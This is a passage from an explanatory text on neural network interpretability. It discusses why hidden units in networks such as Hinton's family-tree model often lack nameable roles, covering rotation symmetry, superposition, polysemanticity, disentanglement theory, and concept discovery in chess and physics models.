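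Quinlan did not print the rules FOIL learned for the families, but later work shows what a rule of this kind looks like. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (2023) defines an uncle as follows:

Uncle(x, y) := ∃a Grandparent(x, a) ∧ Son(a, y) ∧ ¬Father(x, y)

In words, y is x's uncle if y is the son of one of x's grandparents and is not x's father. Every part of this rule has a plain meaning. But Colin has two uncles on Hinton's tree, and the rule finds only Arthur, missing Charles, who is an uncle by marriage. The rule "an uncle is the husband of an aunt" gives exactly the right answers for both families, although it would fail in any family with an unmarried uncle.

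Different rules can also give the same 104 answers. In the family tasks of *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026), sisters must share a mother, but brothers need only share at least one parent. In Hinton's trees all siblings share both parents, so either definition would give the same brothers and sisters. We therefore can't tell from perfect answers which definition a network has learned, or whether it has learned one at all.

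None of these rules uses nationality, generation or branch. A rule that goes from Colin to his aunt and then to her husband stays within the English family without any reference to nationality. A complete and readable account of the task can therefore omit all three features that Hinton found in the person units. But that account would wrongly predict the output of his network, which slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. Someone following the links in the tree would have no reason to include that counterpart.

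Linear relational embedding is closer to a neural network. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represent each person as a vector (a short list of numbers) and each relationship as a matrix, which turns one vector into another. To answer a question, the method multiplies the vector of the person named in the question by the relationship's matrix and picks the person whose vector is closest to the result.

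They illustrate this with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting starts again at 0 after 9. If the digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, "add 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees.

Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices to make this quantity large for each known fact, where b is the correct answer's vector and the sum covers every person's vector v_i:

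exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ_i exp(−‖Ra − v_i‖²)

The numerator rewards a result close to the right person, and the denominator penalises one that is also close to other people. Without the denominator, training could reduce every distance to zero by shrinking all the vectors to zero.

With three numbers per person, the method completed all 112 triples of person, relationship and person, even when Paccanaro and Hinton left 12 triples out of training and the 12 included those for both of Colin's aunts. With an improved training procedure, it could usually still complete all 112 when they left out 28. The method also uses the same vector for a person in the question and in the answer, whereas the two sets of person features in Hinton's 1986 network need not match.

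Here the whole computation can be written in one line, but the numbers in it can still be hard to label. Paccanaro and Hinton also tried the method on a real family of 49 people. When they used only a few numbers per person, they could sometimes recognise what one of the numbers encoded. In one solution, the third number encoded generation in an unexpected way. It was negative for the first, third and fifth generations and positive for the second and fourth, and within each set it got smaller from older to younger generations.

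A simpler experiment shows how much good labels can leave out. Paccanaro and Hinton replaced the 12 relationships with six that ignore sex, such as "spouse" and "parent", and allowed only two numbers per person. One number encoded generation and the sign of the other encoded nationality, so both were easy to label. A reader who knew only a person's nationality and generation could answer the questions behind 48 of the 112 triples. The two numbers themselves gave the right answer for 98, because they also placed people of the same generation and nationality at slightly different points.

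## Why does training not give each unit a single role?

Back-propagation measures error only at the output units, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same error, even if their hidden layers differ. Having units that people can name does not in itself lower that error. Many different hidden layers can give the same outputs, and which one training produces depends on the network's starting weights, its activation function and any extra penalty in the training procedure.

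### Reordering and reversing units

Some of these alternatives don't affect how easy the units are to label. If two of Hinton's six person units swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same totals as before. The six units can be arranged in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders.

Each logistic unit can also be inverted without changing the network's behaviour. Reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from y to 1 − y. If its outgoing weight to a later unit is v, changing that weight to −v and adding v to the later unit's bias gives −v(1 − y) + v = vy, the same input as before. Each of the six units can take either form, giving 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Together with the 720 orders, that makes 46,080 networks with different weights and identical behaviour. For all 30 hidden units of the family network, the same calculation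 gives about 2 × 10²⁶ networks.

The labels still apply after these changes. Reordering may move "generation" from unit 2 to unit 5, and reversing the nationality unit makes it high for Italians instead of the English. Brains have less of this freedom. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that long connections use space and energy in a brain and that neurons come in genetically different types, so neurons can't simply swap places.

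### Rotating a layer

The activations in a linear layer, where each unit's activation is just its total input, can be rotated without losing information, but the rotation can change which labels fit the units. Suppose one unit's activation, A, encodes nationality and another's, B, encodes family branch. The last two columns of the table show the same information after a 45-degree rotation, which replaces A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The table leaves out the youngest generation, who descend from both branches.

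| People | Nationality unit (A) | Branch unit (B) | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Christopher's branch | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| English, Andrew's branch | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Italian, Roberto's branch | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Italian, Pierro's branch | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The first rotated unit is high for Christopher's relatives, low for Pierro's and zero for everyone else, a pattern with no everyday name. A later unit that uses nationality can still compute it by subtracting the second rotated unit from the first and dividing by √2. With that change to the later weights, the network gives the same answers as before. Any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many such networks, and in nearly all of them both units mix nationality with branch.

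Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* using word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Applying any reversible linear transformation to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives a model that behaves identically but has completely different axes. There is therefore no reason to expect any single axis to have a meaning. They say such a layer has no "privileged basis".

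An activation function usually removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Rotating the total inputs before applying the logistic function gives different numbers from rotating its outputs, and changing the later weights generally can't make up the difference. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives direct evidence that the function matters. It tested new activation functions that singled out directions other than the individual units, and after training the activations clustered around those directions instead.

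The logistic function only partly prevents rotation, because it is almost a straight line near zero. Hinton's starting weights were no larger than 0.3, so, ignoring any bias, a person unit's activation starts at no more than 0.574, where a straight line would give 0.575. The person layer is therefore effectively linear when training begins, and little determines which features end up on which units.

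Even after training, the person units are freer than most. Each person has a separate weight into each of these units, so the 24 people can have any patterns of activations between 0 and 1, including rotated ones. Suppose the nationality and branch units have activations of 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 1 and −1. Rotating these patterns by 45 degrees would push some activations outside the range, but shrinking the patterns by a factor of √2 brings them back in. Each person then has one unit at 0.98 or 0.02 and the other at 0.5, and the central units can compensate exactly with larger weights and different biases. The logistic function therefore limits how far these patterns can spread but does not fix their axes. The central units have less freedom because each has only 12 incoming weights and a bias to set its activation for all 104 questions.

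### What weight decay adds

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it can favor one network over another with the same error, but in a linear layer it doesn't favor units that are easy to name. Hinton points out that weight decay amounts to adding the sum of the squared weights to the error. Rotating a linear layer leaves this sum unchanged. In the table, the English people in Christopher's branch have weights of 1 and 1 before the rotation and √2 and 0 after it, and the squares add up to 2 both times. The same holds for the outgoing weights.

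In the logistic version with shrunken patterns, the rotation does change the penalty, but the change does not always favour the labels. The rotation halves the sum of squares for the weights into the two person units, because each person now needs one large weight instead of two. It also doubles the sum for the weights out of them, so the total could rise or fall.

Hinton noticed that weight decay can also split a role between two units. Sometimes two units developed very similar weights, each about half as large as a single unit would have needed. The penalty for one weight of size w is w², while the penalty for two of size w/2 is (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. With w = 4, that is 16 for one unit and 8 for two.

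Splitting a unit in two lowers the total of the squared weights only if two units with smaller weights can together match the effect of the original. They can because the logistic curve flattens. Consider a unit whose incoming weights are 4 for the English and −4 for the Italians, with one outgoing weight of 4. Its activations are about 0.98 and 0.02. Two units with incoming weights of 2 and −2 have activations of about 0.88 and 0.12, so each keeps more than half of the original difference. To match the original unit's effect together, each needs an outgoing weight of about 2.5. The sum of the squared incoming weights falls from 16 to 8 per person, and the sum of the squared outgoing weights falls from 16 to about 13.

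With linear units this saving disappears. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) note in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that four copies of a linear neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, together have the same effect and the same total penalty as the original.

A split role is still easy to label, since "nationality" describes both units. But an experimenter who fixed one unit at its average would see little change in the answers and might wrongly conclude that nationality hardly mattered. In the Sutro Group's rerun, nationality spread over three units without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only cause.

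### Three features in two units

A network can also represent more features than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Each feature has its own direction, a particular combination of activations, and the directions overlap.

Three features fit into two units if their directions point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the activations. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the results, and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

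| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings before the ReLU | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third only | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each feature is read correctly when it is the only one present. When two are present, each reads as half its true value, and when all three are present, each reads as zero. The first unit responds to all three features. Rotating the triangle wouldn't give each unit a single role, because at any angle each unit responds to at least two of the features.

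Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a unit each and always guessing p for the third has an expected error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is about 0.048. At p = 0.5, the triangle is worse, with an error of about 0.56 compared with 0.25 for the alternative. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

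Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and recover artificial features in this way, and found the same dependence on rarity. With five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions, a network whose features were usually present stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. In those networks any overlap between directions adds error, whereas a ReLU removes the error from negative overlap when only one feature is present.

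These networks were built to show superposition, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Language models have the right conditions for superposition, because most features of language are absent from most text. In principle, the number of nearly separate directions grows exponentially with the number of units. But the educational website AISafety.info says networks may not be able to use that many in practice, because they also have to compute with the features they store.

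Superposition is less likely to explain Hinton's unlabelled person units. Nationality divides the 24 people in half, and branch nearly does, so both are well above the one-third threshold in the example. The network also had six units for what may have been only a handful of useful features.

### Polysemantic units without a shortage of units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. AISafety.info describes one in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers tested units like this one, only cats and cars activated them. If the units had been detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should have activated them too.

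Superposition would produce units with several roles, but so would other processes, including chance. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network can end up with such polysemantic units even when it has enough units for every feature. Suppose each of three features settles on whichever of six units happened to start out closest to it. The chance that at least two features share a unit is 1 − (5/6)(4/6), or about 44%. If the shared unit works well enough, further training may never separate the features.

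A unit may also respond to several things because the combination is useful. The AND unit in the exclusive-or network responds to both inputs because the task requires it, and a micro-inference must combine a feature of the person with a feature of the relationship. Whittington and colleagues saw similar mixing in networks with five hidden layers whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the underlying factors. The early layers mixed the factors, and the later layers separated them.

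A third possibility is that each feature has its own direction, but these directions don't line up with the units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this in networks trained on 11 tasks from studies of cognition. They compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They then removed parts of the network and scored how much this damaged one task while sparing the other.

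| Parts removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In the softplus network, 74% of units specialised in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Removing the tanh network's most specialised units reduced the score on the other task to zero. The two tasks were partly separate in that network, but only a rotation revealed the separation.

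The tanh result is more relevant to Hinton's network because the logistic function is a rescaled tanh: 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Weights and biases can absorb the rescaling, so logistic and tanh networks can compute the same things. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the networks studied were recurrent, meaning their units feed back into one another, and they learned very different tasks from Hinton's.

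The way to deal with a polysemantic unit depends on why it is polysemantic. If there are no more features than units, and the features have separate directions, a rotation can give each feature its own axis. Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes. Researchers therefore turn to longer lists of features, such as those produced by sparse autoencoders.

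### When units do line up with single factors

Whittington and colleagues prove that each unit will encode a single factor if the underlying factors are independent, activations are zero or above, and the network keeps its average squared activation (its "energy") as low as possible. The proof also fixes the total variance of the activations, since otherwise the network could minimize its energy by encoding nothing.

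Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range evenly from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes only e₁ needs a bias of 1 to keep its activation from going below zero. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance but can reach −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4. A unit's energy is its variance plus the square of its average activation, which here equals the bias. The energy is therefore 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 for the pure unit and 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29 for the mixed one.

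Whittington and colleagues ran experiments with six independent factors. Simple linear networks separated the factors when training required non-negative activations and penalized both activity and weights. Removing any one of these three constraints produced units that mixed factors. Constraints that encouraged sparsity, meaning that few units are active at once, did not separate the factors.

A correction to the paper narrows the second of its two theorems, which covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors as input. The theorem holds only if the activations are a linear function of the factors. The correction gives a nonlinear code with four units, each responding to both factors, that uses half the energy of the best linear code. A version of this code in which each unit responds to only one factor uses the same energy, so in that case the constraints do not favour either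 version.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether units should mix factors depends on which extreme values occur together, so independence is a stronger requirement than necessary. The mixed unit above needs a large bias only because e₁ is sometimes at its lowest when e₂ is at its highest. If that never happens, a smaller bias is enough and mixing may save energy. When every combination of extremes occurs, the best linear code has one factor per unit, even if the factors are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point made mixed units the best solution.

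The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks. One network had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. When all combinations of region and position occurred, different units represented the two factors. Removing the extreme combinations made units mix the factors much more than introducing an equally strong correlation while keeping those combinations.

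The theory also fits two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as a rodent moves around. In one, rewards appeared only in a few fixed places, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred, and the same cells encoded both. In the other, every combination was possible, and the cells encoded only position.

### Does Hinton's network meet these conditions?

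Hinton's units have non-negative activations, but his training procedure didn't penalize activity. A unit that was on for 23 people incurred no more penalty than one that was on for a single person. Without such a penalty, the lower limit of zero has no special importance, and the theory doesn't predict that his units would be pure.

If there were such a penalty, the theory would predict that nationality gets its own units in his family trees. Nationality passes the test easily because every combination of generation and branch occurs in both families. Generation and branch fail it because nobody in the youngest generation belongs to just one branch.

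To apply the exact condition, we treat generation as increasing in equal steps and the youngest people as halfway between the branches. The table compares two pure units with two mixed units that carry the same information and have the same sum of squared weights.

| Group in each family | People | Generation unit | Branch unit | Mixed unit 1 | Mixed unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest, Christopher's or Roberto's branch | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
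| Oldest, Andrew's or Pierro's branch | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Middle, Christopher's or Roberto's branch | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Middle, Andrew's or Pierro's branch | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Youngest, both branches | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the 12 people in a family, the squared activations add up to 3 for the pure pair and 2.67 for the mixed pair. The mixed pair uses less energy, so an energy-saving linear network would encode this tree with units that no kinship term describes exactly. If each branch had its own grandchildren, the mixed units would need much larger biases, and the pure pair would use less energy.

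Hinton's network went against the prediction by using separate units for generation and branch. The Sutro Group's rerun did too, because two of its units mixed nationality with branch, and the theory predicts separate units for those. Neither result counts against the theory, since neither network had a penalty on activity. But the theory can't explain why Hinton found three units he could name. His starting weights may have mattered as much as the structure of the families.

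Dorrell and colleagues warn that a unit may look mixed only because the experimenter doesn't know what it encodes. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its neurons encoded just one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third responded to a mixture of those two. In the family network, a unit that encoded only whether a person had married in would be active for two of the six people in each middle generation. Someone checking only for nationality, generation and branch might take it for an unreliable generation unit.

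### Do rotated axes look any different?

Early tests on image networks gave conflicting results about whether single units are more meaningful than arbitrary directions in a layer. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single units seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. In 2017 Bau and colleagues concluded the opposite. After they rotated a layer's axes at random, fewer axes matched recognisable concepts, whereas the rotation would have made no difference if units were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

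More recent work supports an intermediate position. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, and measured the correlation between matched units on held-out sentences. When they repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons. Two models that differed only in their random starting point had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about the same amount.

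The original axes also matched human brain activity slightly better. Rotation reduced the average correlation with brain scans of people reading the same sentences from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. But when De Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation, it matched brain activity much better than the original axes did. They describe the original axes as "partially canonical" and report that Khosla and colleagues had already found privileged axes in networks for vision and hearing.

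Some theory suggests why different networks might develop similar units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers two networks with ReLU or softplus units whose adjacent layers are the same up to a linear transformation. If the task is hard enough and the networks make real use of their nonlinear functions, the individual units must also match, apart from their order and scale. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which all the best non-negative codes differ only in the order of their units. But a unit that recurs in every network may still have no clear label. The mixed units for generation and branch would be an example if training an energy-saving network produced them every time.

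De Varda and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the axes match properties that people have names for, such as grammatical correctness, word categories, and ratings of how pleasant a word is or which senses it involves. The original axes again matched better than rotated ones. Most units could still be polysemantic, because a unit that responds to several things can favour one of them more than a random combination of units would.

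## Why can a unit's role lack a name in the task's vocabulary?

A unit may have a single, consistent role and still be hard to label because no ordinary word describes that role. This could easily happen in the family network. If a person unit is either on or off, it divides the 24 people into two groups, and there are 2²³ − 1 = 8,388,607 ways to do that. Kinship language has names for very few of them. The task uses 36 words (24 people's names and 12 relationships), which form 36³ = 46,656 three-word strings, many of them nonsense. Even if every string named a different division, they would cover less than 1% of the possible divisions.

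We can still describe any division exactly by listing the people in the smaller group, which never has more than 12. So a role without a name is one that takes a long description, and that description may not show what the listed people have in common.

### Eight ways to tell the couples apart

The labels nationality, generation and branch settle 96 of the 104 questions. In the English family, the remaining ones ask for the husbands of Victoria and Margaret and the wives of James and Charles. One more unit could settle all four if it separated Victoria from Margaret and James from Charles. Eight divisions of the six middle-generation people do this:

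| One group | The other group | Short description of the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret, Charles | Arthur, Victoria, James, Jennifer | Married in |
| Victoria, James | Arthur, Margaret, Jennifer, Charles | Has children |
| Margaret, James | Arthur, Victoria, Jennifer, Charles | Christopher's children-in-law |
| Victoria, Charles | Arthur, Margaret, James, Jennifer | Andrew's children-in-law |
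| Arthur, Victoria, James | Margaret, Jennifer, Charles | None |
| Victoria, James, Jennifer | Arthur, Margaret, Charles | None |
| Arthur, Victoria, Charles | Margaret, James, Jennifer | None |
| Victoria, Jennifer, Charles | Arthur, Margaret, James | None |

Only "married in" and "has children" are general terms. The two in-law descriptions each depend on a particular person, and "in-law" is not one of the task's 12 relationships. The other four divisions separate the couples just as well but have no ordinary name. Across both families, any one of 524,288 divisions of the 24 people would settle all eight remaining questions. Training might favour those that the later layers can use more easily, whether or not they have English names.

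The table also shows that one function can fit several names. If an experimenter finds that a unit matters only for questions about these marriages, that result fits "married in" and "has children" equally well. Even a full list of the people who activate the unit may fit more than one name. Among these six, Margaret and Charles are the only ones who married in and the only ones without a brother or sister in the tree. Victoria and James are the only parents and the only ones without a nephew. To choose between such names, the experimenter would need new people, such as an only child born into the family.

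### Finding terms and laws together

Hinton compared features with scientific terms such as "acid" and "salt", which helps to explain why a useful feature may have no name at first. He noted that scientists find laws much more easily when they already have the right terms. Otherwise they have to look for terms and laws together, using rough definitions to formulate a law and then using the law's apparent exceptions to refine the definitions.

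Hinton saw a parallel in how training adjusts a network. In the family network, the weights into the person units act as definitions and the weights further up act as laws, and back-propagation changes both in response to the same errors. He described this as a search through possible sets of divisions. With six on-off person units, there are about 5 × 10³⁸ such sets.

### Smolensky's subconceptual level

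Smolensky (1988) argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numerical variables in neural network models of thought correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. On this view, an ordinary concept is a pattern over many units, so we shouldn't expect a single unit to match a word.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, objected that such features do not distinguish neural networks from conventional symbol-manipulating programs, which can also use features finer than everyday concepts. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), the computer scientist John McCarthy questioned whether moving to a lower level would help, and suggested that there may be no complete theory at that level either.

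The family network fits Smolensky's claim only in part, because single units encode nationality and generation, which are ordinary concepts. The unnamed divisions in the table also group the same six people differently from "married in", but no more finely. *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a similar mixture in networks that process words, where one hidden unit might connect strongly to nouns and another to verbs, while other units are much harder to interpret. A unit can therefore lack a name because its role is too fine or too coarse for the vocabulary, or because it cuts across the vocabulary's categories.

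### Networks that treat different notes as the same

The psychologist Michael Dawson found hidden units whose roles were too coarse to have names in the task's vocabulary. In *Classifying Chords with Strange Circles* (2018), he trained a network to tell whether a three-note chord was major, minor, diminished or augmented, whatever its starting note. The network had 28 input units, one for each key on a short piano keyboard, four hidden units and four output units. Its training set had 144 chords, covering every combination of four types, 12 starting notes and three arrangements. The network learned to classify them all in 576 sweeps through the set.

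The weights into the hidden units formed regular patterns along the keyboard. In the first unit the pattern repeated every three keys, so the notes A, C, D♯ and F♯ had roughly the same weight. In the second and third units it repeated every four keys. In the fourth, the weights alternated in sign from key to key, except at the highest C, which appeared in only one chord.

Musicians call a set of notes at equal steps an interval cycle. Starting at A and going up four piano keys at a time gives A, C♯, F and A again, a "circle of major thirds". Steps of three keys give a "circle of minor thirds". Dawson called such circles "strange circles" when a hidden unit treated all the notes in a circle as the same note. Western music theory assumes 12 different notes, but the first unit distinguished only three groups of notes, the second and third each distinguished four, and the fourth distinguished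 two, judging by the signs of its weights.

We can see why these groups are useful by sorting the notes of each chord into circles:

| Chord on A | Notes | Circles of major thirds | Circles of minor thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A, C♯, E | A and C♯ together, E apart | A apart, C♯ and E together |
| Minor | A, C, E | A apart, C and E together | A and C together, E apart |
| Diminished | A, C, D♯ | All apart | All together |
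| Augmented | A, C♯, F | All together | All apart |

The same pattern holds for any starting note and any arrangement of the chord. Dawson's hidden units have a bell-shaped activation function, so they are active only when their total input is close to zero. The three notes of an augmented chord all have the same weight in the second unit, so their total is far from zero if that weight is large. Two of the notes in a diminished chord have opposite weights in this unit and cancel out.

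Someone who knew only the terms for chords and keys would have had trouble labelling these units. Dawson could describe nearly all of the incoming weights using interval cycles, a concept from music theory. Theorists had mostly used interval cycles to study atonal music, which has no central note, whereas the chords in this task are basic to tonal music.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Networks that learn modular addition, in which counting starts again at 0 after a fixed number, also contain a role that sounds strange in the task's vocabulary. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain one such network, which Liu and colleagues studied in 2022. The paper plots the two weighted combinations of activations that vary most across the embeddings, the learned lists of activations that represent the input numbers. The numbers lie around a circle. To add two numbers,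 the network averages their positions and gives the answer for the slice of the circle in which the average falls.

The method works because of a property of circles. If there are n numbers, number a sits at the angle α = 360° × a/n, with coordinates cos α and sin α. Mathematicians call these Fourier terms. The midpoint between a and a second number b, at angle β, is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

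The second factor depends only on the sum of the angles. The first affects the midpoint's distance from the centre and can reverse its direction. With five numbers, 0 to 4, the points are 72 degrees apart. The pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5 are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 3 and 4. Their midpoints lie at 72, 72 and 252 degrees, so the third is directly opposite the other two. If the network answers 2 for both directions, it is right for all three pairs.

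A single unit that carried only the cosine would have the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for 0 to 4, so it would treat 1 and 4 alike, and also 2 and 3. Labels such as "odd", "even" or "large" would not fit, but "cosine" would fit exactly. In the trained network, however, the circle appears in weighted combinations of units, and single units need not match a cosine exactly. Kitouni and colleagues also point out that networks trained on simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms, or several at once, depending on their starting weights and settings. Someone who knows about the circle still has to check whether a particular network uses it.

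### A helix in nuclear physics

Kitouni and colleagues then applied the same approach to atomic nuclei, which physicists do not fully understand. They trained networks on data about 3,363 nuclei. The inputs were the numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N), and the outputs included the nucleus's size and its binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart. Each value of Z or N started as a separate item, like the people in Hinton's network, so the networks had to learn how the numbers relate.

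When they plotted the three combinations of activations that varied most, the neutron numbers lay in order along a helix. This shape has no place in the description of the task as two whole numbers in and a measurement out. To interpret it, Kitouni and colleagues compared it with a formula that physicists have used since the 1930s:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

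Here A is the total number of protons and neutrons. The first term makes the binding energy E grow with the size of the nucleus. The next three lower it to account for particles at the surface, repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between protons and neutrons. The last term depends on whether Z and N are odd or even.

They fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its dimensions to see how the predictions would change. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as the first term would. Widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which they thought was probably linked to the imbalance term. The embeddings for protons also separated odd numbers from even ones.

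This is better evidence than a visual resemblance because the researchers changed the representation and measured the effect. A network trained on energies calculated from the formula, not real measurements, also developed a similar spiral. But the researchers fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, and its dimensions match the formula's terms only loosely. The result also depended on already having a good formula for comparison. Without it, we could call the representation a helix but would know little about what that shape does.

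### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from examples

Researchers have tried to find chess concepts that people do not have yet. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts.

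The match may depend on the layer. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may encode familiar ones in a form the tests missed.

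Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched directly for unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, they compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had explored. They looked for a weighted combination of a few of a layer's units that was higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the worse ones, or lower at every step, since a plan may be meant to avoid something. Each combination was a candidate for a concept behind the plan.

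Schut and colleagues next tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept. They used a version that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them better than human games did. This comparison is an imperfect measure of novelty, since human players might know an idea but seldom use it.

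Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever seeing a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
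| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few players and no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general, but think this is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves.

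One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange. Chess players have terms for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but they had none for the situations in which AlphaZero combines them. Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the examples of this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If that improvement is real, a person can partly learn a concept from examples without being able to put it into words.

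### Coining words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts like these. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume a network's concept is the same as their own. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a language-model unit whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment_M", M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

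They also showed how to give a language model a new word. They added an embedding for the word and trained only that embedding, using pairs of responses in which one had the desired quality and the other lacked it. The model's behaviour could therefore change only when the new word appeared in a prompt.

One experiment aimed to capture the model's own idea of a good response. Researchers asked Gemma, a Google model, to score several of its answers to each question, then trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for responses that were "extremely not" good. The second request made Gemma refuse to provide a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The negative wording had not appeared in training, so the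 new word worked in combination with ordinary ones. The difference in scores was fairly small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4.

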